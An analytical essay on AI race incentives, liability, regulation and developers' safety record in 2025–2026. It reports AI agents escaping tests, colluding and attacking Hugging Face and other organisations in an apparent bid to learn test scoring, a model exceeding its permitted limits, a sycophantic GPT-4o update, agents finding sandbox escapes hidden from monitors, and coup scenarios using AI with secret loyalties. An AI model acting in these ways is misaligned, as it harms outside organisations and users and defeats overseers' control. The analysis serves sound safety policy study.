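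Suppose a company can spend several more months testing its AGI before release. The tests would cut the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $100 billion to the world (0.001 × $100 trillion). But the delay would cut the company's chance of leading the AGI market, a position worth $1 trillion, by 5 percentage points, which costs the company an expected $50 billion.

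Testing is clearly worthwhile for the world. The $50 billion may not even be a loss to the world, because customers still get AGI if a competitor wins the prize instead.

But the company is worth $1 trillion, so it can't lose more than that however bad the disaster is. Testing would reduce its expected loss by only $1 billion (0.001 × $1 trillion) and would cost $50 billion, so it doesn't test.

Nobody in this example is malicious or misjudges the danger. The result depends on assuming that the company bears only 1% of the losses from a disaster and that a short delay makes it much less likely to win. If the tests lowered its chance of winning by less than 0.1 percentage points, running them would be in the company's interest. The argument is therefore much stronger when several companies are close together than when one is far ahead.

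### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

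A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. It is easiest to find if nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε gains and loses as follows:

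- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so it gains ε × s × e/μ.
- It might have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it ε/n.

The team keeps cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens at

s = μ/(e × n)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. More teams and more enmity both lower s. A higher μ raises it, because skill then matters more and cutting corners helps less.

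Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

The race is more dangerous here when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. Extra teams usually raise the risk too, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case, a larger field makes it less likely that a weak team wins by taking desperate risks.

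There is some evidence that people choose less safe development when they fall behind a competitor. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to the opponent's earlier choices. The game was simplified, though, and a chief executive whose decisions might kill people has more to consider than the participants did.

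The model also assumes a single finish line. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may have no end point, and that companies that enter a market later often do better because they can learn from the leader's mistakes. If being second is only a small disadvantage, developers have much less reason to cut corners.

### Do rivals need to know more about each other?

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that information about rivals' capabilities can raise or lower risk. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, but states that learn they are close have reason to compete harder. The evidence on the transparency that many people want from AI companies is therefore more mixed than the earlier finding about information seems to suggest.

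In Armstrong's model, each team also chooses its safety level only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can speed up or pause at any time in response to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company can hide its progress until it deploys a system, it can build a longer lead before its rival reacts, which makes breaking a mutual slowdown more profitable.

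The two results are compatible. A company may gamble more if it knows how strong a rival is, but promises are more valuable when companies can check whether rivals have kept them. Companies already learn a good deal about one another's strength from published test scores, so they can hardly keep it secret. Monitoring whether they keep their agreements is likely to be more useful.

### Numbers for a race between three laboratories

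In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the hurry to develop frontier AI comes from competition. Gan considers three laboratories that decide how much computing power to devote to making their models more capable. A catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three, but a laboratory that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

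| Arrangement | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate decisions, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One speed rule for all three | 69 months | 6% |

A racing laboratory demands a larger gain in safety in return for waiting than the common rule does. Under the common rule, another month's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival from, say, 50% to about 50.1%. A racing laboratory would accept the delay only if the chance rose to about 54%, because it counts just a third of the danger its speed creates and because waiting would reduce its chance of winning the prize.

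These numbers are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% risk from a published scenario and chose the strength of competition so that racing laboratories would use half their computing power for research, as the scenario assumed. The model therefore isn't evidence that competition is this strong in reality, but it is more useful for comparing remedies. If every laboratory had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall only to about 54%, because the laboratories would respond to the extra safety by going faster. The auditing that six technology companies promised in the White House accord of September 2026 doesn't slow the race in the model, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed. One laboratory slowing down alone would achieve much less than a common rule.

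### The unilateralist's curse

Even if all the companies cared only about the common good, they could release a dangerous system too readily, because a release needs only one of them to think it is a good idea. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859 for a touch of home and some hunting. Many other people could have done so earlier but hadn't. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

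The mathematics is simple. If each of N people has a chance p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the action's true value is −1 and people's estimates of it vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of thinking the action is good. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people, 58% with five and 82% with ten.

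AI companies read the same research and hire from one another, so their errors are probably not independent. If they all made exactly the same errors, adding companies would add no risk of this kind. But people who think AGI is very dangerous are less likely to found a company to build it, so those who do may underestimate the danger from the start.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone hold back enough to cancel the bias toward acting. They can do this by sharing evidence, deferring to the group, or considering how likely they are to be right if everyone else disagrees. In one version of their model, people know that good and bad initiatives are equally common. Each member of a group of two should then act only if they estimate an initiative's value at more than 0.54. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1.

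The principle of conformity has costs. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that even the principle's proponents concede that history does not clearly support it. Many valuable advances came from people who ignored a cautious majority. The unilateralist's curse also applies to blocking AGI. If any one of several regulators could block a system, the most pessimistic would decide, and the world might lose a beneficial AGI. The case for conformity is therefore strongest where acting could cause an irreversible catastrophe, since people who wait can usually still try a good idea later.

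Changing the financial incentives would not remove this problem, because a developer who believes its system is safe has no reason to fear a fine for causing a disaster.

### What makes cooperation easier

If companies would all prefer a safer race, they have a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from mutual restraint but each has reason to break it. Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, identify five things that help companies to cooperate. Suppose a company can be careful or careless and thinks that its rival will be careful with probability p. It should be careful if

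p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

A developer's payoff is a if both developers are careful, b if only it is careful, c if only it is careless, and d if both are careless.

To see how this works, let a = 10, b = 0, c = 8 and d = 3. These payoffs are made up. The company should then be careful only if it is more than 60% sure of its rival. High trust is the first of the five factors, and each of the others lowers the amount of trust it needs:

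| Factor | Example | Change in payoff | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Joint safety research makes both products better | a rises to 12 | 43% |
| Low exposure | A careful company that falls behind can soon catch up | b rises to 2 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Customers avoid a product that its maker rushed | c falls to 5 | 38% |
| Shared downside | A careless industry faces harsh new laws | d falls to 1 | 33% |

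If being the only careless company had a payoff of 12, more than that of mutual care, no amount of trust would be enough to secure cooperation until someone changed the payoffs. This is why a very large prize for the winner is so damaging to cooperation. Close competition also makes cooperation harder, because a small saving in time can then decide who leads.

Other industries have tried to police themselves, with varying success. American nuclear plants have the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects them and spreads good practice, and the chemical industry has a programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that people generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real penalties. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists,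 suggests that AI developers could form a mutual insurance company, which would give each a financial reason to inspect and police the others. But a mutual insurer has only its members' money, which would not cover the largest disasters.

### Power in few hands

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. Elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

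Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that advanced AI could let a few people seize power without the help of such troops, even in established democracies. They describe three ways in which this could happen:

- A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person.
- The leader of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test and then take part in a coup after the armed forces had deployed them.
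- A few people could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, and use them to gain power until nobody could stop them.

Using AI to carry out a coup is the most serious example of use that serves the owner at others' expense. It doesn't require the AI to escape control, because the plotters need a system that does what they want. The legal penalties that help deter companies from causing accidents also work badly here, because people who carry out a successful coup can appoint the judges.

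The argument is weaker for systems that only give advice. A coup by robots would require armed forces that had already handed much of their work to machines, which would take years and give other people time to object. Employees might also discover a secret loyalty in a system and report it. And if several companies are only months apart in development, none of them has exclusive access to the most powerful abilities for long.

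Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams to reduce the pressure to cut corners, but a merged project would give its leaders the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. In Gan's model, laboratories slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule if they all publish their capability findings immediately, because none can then get ahead. But open publication creates the opposite problem by also giving the findings to foreign competitors and anyone who wants to misuse them.

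Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose ways to spread control of AI without adding competitors. Developers would adopt rules that forbid their systems to help anyone, including the developers' own leaders, stage a coup. Outsiders would check systems for secret loyalties, and several independent groups would have access to the most capable models. Governments would buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. These measures could work while people outside the project still have the power to insist on them, so governments would need to put them in place early.

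### Customers, courts and reputations

The incentive argument leaves out most of what makes companies careful. Drug companies also want to beat their competitors to market, yet they don't usually sell untested medicines. Askell and colleagues think the best explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have made drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. If the same happened in AI, developers would have strong reasons to be responsible.

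Customers already want much of what safety researchers want. A bank will not let an AI agent move money if it ignores instructions, and a hospital will not keep a system that invents test results. An agent that pursues its own goals would be both dangerous and a bad product, so companies have a commercial reason to pay for alignment research. Large customers, unlike individual consumers, can also demand evidence before they buy.

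Courts and reputation also give developers reasons to deploy AGI responsibly. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, regulators around the world grounded the model, and the crashes and grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion. An AI company depends even more on trust, since its customers can often switch to a competitor's model within days. Its employees also care how their work affects the world, and the best of them can easily find other jobs.

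This reply is convincing for faults that happen often and harm the customer, but much less so for rare disasters. If a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a catastrophe, its customers will most likely see years of excellent service and conclude it is safe. Customers also have little reason to pay to protect strangers. An employer that replaces its staff with AI may be delighted with the product even though the workers lost their jobs.

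Liability has a more definite limit, because no court can take more from a company than the company has. With the $1 trillion company from the earlier example, a test that cuts the chance of disaster by 0.1 points has these values:

| Size of disaster | Value of the test to the world | Value of the test to the company |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
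| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| $100 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion |

Full liability would make the company account for all harm up to $1 trillion. Beyond that point, a worse disaster gives it no further reason to be careful. The test would be worth $50 billion to the company only if a court could take $50 trillion from it. Concern for its reputation stops working as an incentive at about the same point, since a bankrupt company has no future sales to lose. It can also stop working earlier, if the harm is so diffuse that nobody knows whom to blame.

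### Developers who would die too

The head of an AI company would presumably die, along with her family, in a catastrophe that killed everyone. This seems to be her strongest reason to be careful, and unlike the threat of a fine, it doesn't depend on a court.

Its strength depends on the size of the risk. Suppose an executive owns 1% of the company in the example. Skipping the test raises her chance of death by 0.1 percentage points and the expected value of her shares by $500 million. If she weighed only the money against her life, she would choose the test only if she valued her life at $500 billion or more. This probably overstates how much the money would sway her, because someone who is already very rich gains little from another $500 million. But she may also want to be first for fame or power, or because she distrusts her competitors.

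Fear of death gives a developer less reason to hold back if she thinks a rival would take the same risk anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe which would strike everyone makes no difference to the decision to race, however large it is. If she would be equally likely to die whoever deployed first, that danger gives her no reason to let the rival go first.

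That conclusion doesn't always hold, because one company's restraint can change what the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when disaster is unlikely enough, racing is the only outcome of the kind they study. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or mutual restraint can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. At high levels of risk, racing can't last, even between companies that care only about profit.

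*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries that can either race or observe a moratorium. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose the countries are evenly matched, and racing alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. Suppose also that each country values its own safe win at 1, the other's at 0.6 and a catastrophe at 0. If both stop, each can expect 0.8. A country that broke the moratorium could expect only about 0.78, so neither has a reason to break it. But if one country is racing, the other can expect 0.68 from racing and about 0.66 from stopping. Both may therefore keep racing even though each would be better off if both stopped.

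Self-interest can support restraint if developers think the danger is high and believe that others will hold back too, but it gives them much less reason to be careful if they think the danger is small. More importantly, a selfish developer has reason to care how likely a fatal disaster is, but hardly any reason to care how many other people it would kill, and so would fear a catastrophe that killed only the people in the laboratory about as much as one that killed eight billion.

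### Rules that apply before a disaster

Regulation can avoid this limit because it can apply before anything goes wrong. In the worked example, a law could fine any company that released an AGI without the extra tests. If the company was certain to be caught, a $50 billion fine would be enough to make testing pay, and a company worth $1 trillion could afford it. Requiring every competitor to run the same tests would also remove most of the $50 billion cost of testing, because no company would fall behind by doing so.

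Governments already treat nuclear power in roughly this way. American law currently caps what the industry must pay after an accident at about $16 billion, although a severe accident could cost far more. The country relies on licences and inspections to prevent one.

AI is hard to regulate well. Askell and colleagues note that even developers struggle to predict how their systems will fail, so a regulator may demand useless tests or miss dangerous systems. Companies can also move to countries with weaker rules. Regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within one state, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that controlling one between states is difficult. A government that fears falling behind another country may tolerate risks it would not accept from a company.

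Customers, courts and reputation therefore become less adequate restraints as the possible harm grows, and self-preservation helps mainly if developers think disaster is likely. Advance regulation is the only one of these restraints that governments can strengthen in proportion to the harm. It can also make companies pay for social costs, for example through a tax on AI profits that supports people who lose their jobs. Regulation protects people least when the government wants to misuse AGI, because those who should enforce the rules are breaking them. Independent courts, a free press and officials who can refuse an order would matter more in that case, and they would have to keep their power after AI had taken over much of the state's work.

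## How AI developers have deployed their systems so far

If AI companies have too little reason to be careful, their record in 2025 and 2026 should show safety commitments weakened as competition increased, accidents admitted late and products released despite warnings. If customers, courts and concern for their reputations keep them careful, the record should show restraint instead. Holding back a product is weak evidence of care when the company loses nothing by it, because even a careless company would do that.

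Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which both publish a good deal about their safety work and accidents. A company that looks better than they do may be disclosing less.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The rules set precautions for each level of AI capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before reaching the next level.

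In the May 2025 version, Anthropic applied this to training as well as release. If a model in training became capable enough to need the company's stricter security standard before that standard was in place, Anthropic would pause training. If it already had such a model and no way to secure it, even temporarily, it would delete the model.

Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect. The policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says Anthropic cannot commit to the second list unilaterally. The company's reasoning is close to that of the race models. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.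 Anthropic also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

This is unusually direct support for the incentive argument, because the company itself gives competition as its reason. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of competitive pressure.

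Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could do the work of a top research team, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

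Both situations will probably be rare. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The other situation requires every competitor to have strong precautions that outsiders can see, because a single competitor without them releases Anthropic from the promise. If each of four competitors had an independent 80% chance of having such precautions, all four would have them only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

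The old promise also had an exception. In a footnote to the 2025 version, Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would have had to identify such a competitor before using that exception, whereas now it has to delay only if it has evidence about its competitors. A lack of evidence therefore favors going ahead.

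At the same time, Anthropic added a requirement that it publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information, the company must submit it to an outside reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic. If the company justifies going ahead by arguing that other developers' models are already dangerous, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to protect the company's mission.

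Anthropic has since strengthened these rules in one way and weakened them in another, according to its own log. In April 2026 it let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped sharing the complete reports with all regular staff and now has to share them with only 200 employees. That removes part of a safeguard, since Anthropic had argued in February that many employees would see the complete reports and could object if the public version hid too much.

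*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some now regard every laboratory's safety commitments as worthless, which goes too far. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 before it was sure the model needed them, and version 3.0 of its policy promises to maintain or improve those protections. But the company gave up a guarantee about more capable models, which it had not yet built and for which a guarantee would matter most.

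### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI made a smaller change in the same direction in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to handle severe risks. Under the revised version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has actually changed, publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

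The requirement to tell the public is valuable because it would at least warn governments that standards were falling. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because it gets easier to meet as the models already on sale become more dangerous and another one makes less difference. If each of five companies added two percentage points to the chance of a disaster, each could honestly call its share small, even though together they added about ten.

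Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped requiring its staff to test whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, and made the test voluntary. The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

OpenAI has since moved the other way. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework again, this time to apply tougher safeguards, because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it first set in 2023. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company denied that it was only reacting to the Hugging Face attack a month earlier. Still, it loosened its rules during fierce competition and tightened them after an accident, which suggests that competition weakens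 commitments and that accidents can restore them.

### Accidents and when the public heard of them

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them left the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored.

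Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found out that its own agents were probably responsible.

Anthropic's accidents were smaller but took longer to become public. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that one of the models, Mythos 5, had published harmful software that ran on 15 systems. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

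| Event | When it happened | When the developer told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April 2026 | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Before 30 July, with detailed reports on 26 August |
| An OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot during training | 20 September | By 25 September |
| OpenAI resumes training its most capable models | 1 October | 23 October |

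These delays may occur because a company knows about an accident and keeps quiet, or because it doesn't know. The long delays in the table seem to come mostly from not knowing. That is better than concealment, but it doesn't refute the incentive argument, which also implies that companies will spend too little on looking for accidents, because monitoring costs money and brings in none until an accident becomes public.

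OpenAI could evidently have monitored its systems more closely. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that by mid-August the company had a monitoring system designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. OpenAI built this in about a month once it had a strong reason to. In fairness, few people had predicted an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents, and precautions look more obvious afterwards.

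OpenAI disclosed a good deal once it knew about the incidents. It let METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigate and publish what they found. It also reviewed its models' past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That number suggests that the incidents publicly known by the summer were a small part of the total. Some of the organisations must have waited weeks or months to be told.

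Outside scrutiny also has its limits. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a trial review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company now contains, tests and monitors its models from research to release, and includes a section on disclosing incidents. Outsiders can hold the company to this published procedure, though nobody can yet tell how well it works.

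### A release despite a warning

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered its users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but it scored well on standard tests and a small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. It released the model on the basis of the good results, and later called this the wrong decision. The problem came partly from a change in training that gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often reward flattering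 answers.

This is only weak evidence that the company ignored danger. The testers' warning was vague, nobody at OpenAI seems to have thought the update could seriously hurt anyone, and the company withdrew it within days. It also promised to let behaviour problems block future releases even when the metrics are good.

But the case weakens the argument that pressure from customers makes companies careful. Customers punish a product that annoys them or loses them money, but they are less likely to punish a harmful one they enjoy. Users in the trial liked the faulty version, and their approval helped persuade OpenAI to release it. A lonely or unwell person may like a flattering chatbot even more than other people do and have more to lose from it.

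GPT-6 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the announcement.

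OpenAI had acted on the warning before it released Astra. Since 7 August, it had been holding back Astra work that did not meet stricter controls. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use Astra's full abilities. If these safeguards hold, this was responsible deployment of a dangerous system. The weakness is that OpenAI both measured the danger and decided whether its own safeguards were good enough, only two weeks after announcing that it was rewriting the rules for doing so.

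### Pauses and shelved models

Companies held back more in the second half of 2026 than a simple version of the incentive argument would predict:

| Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
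| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic, November | Its next big training run | At least six weeks |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results, and developers rely on it heavily when they train agents.)

Anthropic also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its models in August. In mid-September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together, since a company could act on its own when it had a reason to. His example gives this view some support, but the delay is hard to judge without knowing what was wrong with the model or what Meta gave up by waiting.

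Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that the company's pauses kept staff from proceeding with their work until the new requirements were met, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says the new monitoring takes about 20% more computing power. If that applied to a whole training run, a ten-week run would take twelve weeks on the same machines.

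The August and September pauses lasted 25 days in total. If the leading companies are three months apart, that is more than a quarter of the leader's advantage. The loss was probably smaller, because each pause stopped only some of the work and researchers could do other things, but that is still far more than a company would give up just for appearances.

It is harder to infer companies' motives from the pauses, because most of them came after an accident. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or to care only about profit. A careful company would almost certainly pause after its agents had attacked another business, say 95% of the time. A company that cared only about profit might pause 80% of the time, because its customers and the government were watching. Seeing the pause should then raise the observer's confidence that the company is careful from 50% to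 only 54% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80)).

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the model did not reliably stay within its permitted limits in internal tests. OpenAI found the fault before the model had harmed anyone outside the company, and gave up a planned product because of it. If a careful company would do this 90% of the time and a purely commercial one 40%, the observer's confidence that OpenAI is careful should rise from 50% to 69%. These percentages are guesses. A company with no interest in other people's safety might also have shelved the model, because a model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product.

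Developers' motives matter less if the incentives keep working. Customers, journalists and politicians were paying attention in the autumn of 2026, and OpenAI's behavior was consistent with that pressure working. The timing also suggests that developers find restraint easier when their competitors also show it. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in August without any agreement, and each then had less to fear from the other.

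OpenAI also decided when to end the pause without needing any outsider's agreement. Before resuming training on 1 October, it had teams of its own agents look for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including some that gave them access to the internet, and OpenAI repaired these flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's claim that it found no way out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This was a serious test, and its results justified the pause. But ruling out only trivial exploits is weak assurance when the agents had just found flaws nobody knew about.

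### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators from published documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. The indicators covered six areas, including current harms, risk assessment and plans for controlling much more capable systems. Independent experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute combined their grades.

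Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies, including Meta and xAI, about a D. No company got higher than a D for "existential safety", which covers whether a company has a credible plan for keeping AGI or superintelligence under control. All of them did better on the harms of their present products than on the dangers of the more advanced systems they said they were trying to build.

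The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, which may affect its choice of indicators, though the experts set the grades. The index also measures what companies publish more easily than what they do, so a company can score well for a long safety policy that it then ignores, and one that works carefully in private gets little credit. The grades predate Anthropic dropping its promise to pause and the accidents and pauses of 2026, so they describe the companies' plans better than how those plans worked in practice.

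The companies that talk most about safety scored highest in the ranking, which gives some support to the argument that a careful developer improves matters by taking part. There is less support for the idea that their example raises everyone else's standards, since most of Anthropic's competitors were still near the bottom of the scale more than two years after it published its policy.

### Laws and accords

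GovAI points out that lawmakers used AI developers' voluntary policies as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. As a result, companies can now face penalties for breaking some promises they used to be free to abandon.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. But each company writes its own framework, and can weaken it if it publishes the new version with a justification. A few weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about a millionth of what Anthropic is worth.

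The law also defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control generally counts only if it kills or injures someone, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might not qualify. New York's RAISE Act will add a second set of reporting rules from January 2027.

The European Union has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, examine a model, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion, whereas in the earlier worked example only a fine of about $50 billion made extra testing financially worthwhile. The Commission's power to restrict a model or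 have it withdrawn from the European market is probably a bigger threat, because a company would lose sales for as long as the order lasted. OpenAI has published a separate document on how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, so it is at least taking them into account.

The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker than either law because no court can enforce it. A company that broke it would harm only its reputation and its dealings with the government. The outside auditors the companies promised to hire could still be useful if they publish their findings, since the accidents of 2026 came to light partly because someone later reviewed what had happened.

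All of these rules do more to reveal how companies behave than to change their incentives. None of them sets a common limit on the pace of development or requires every developer to run the same tests before training or releasing a model.

### Anthropic's stock listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its initial public offering raised more money than any before it (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The company set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). The shares closed their first day at just over $97, up from the offering price of $83 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

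Anthropic's outside shareholders cannot simply outvote the people in charge, though a common worry about such a listing is that shareholders will demand profits at the expense of safety. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally weigh its mission against profit.

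This protects the company from impatient shareholders only as long as the founders stay careful. It doesn't protect the public if the founders are reckless, because no outside investor could remove them.

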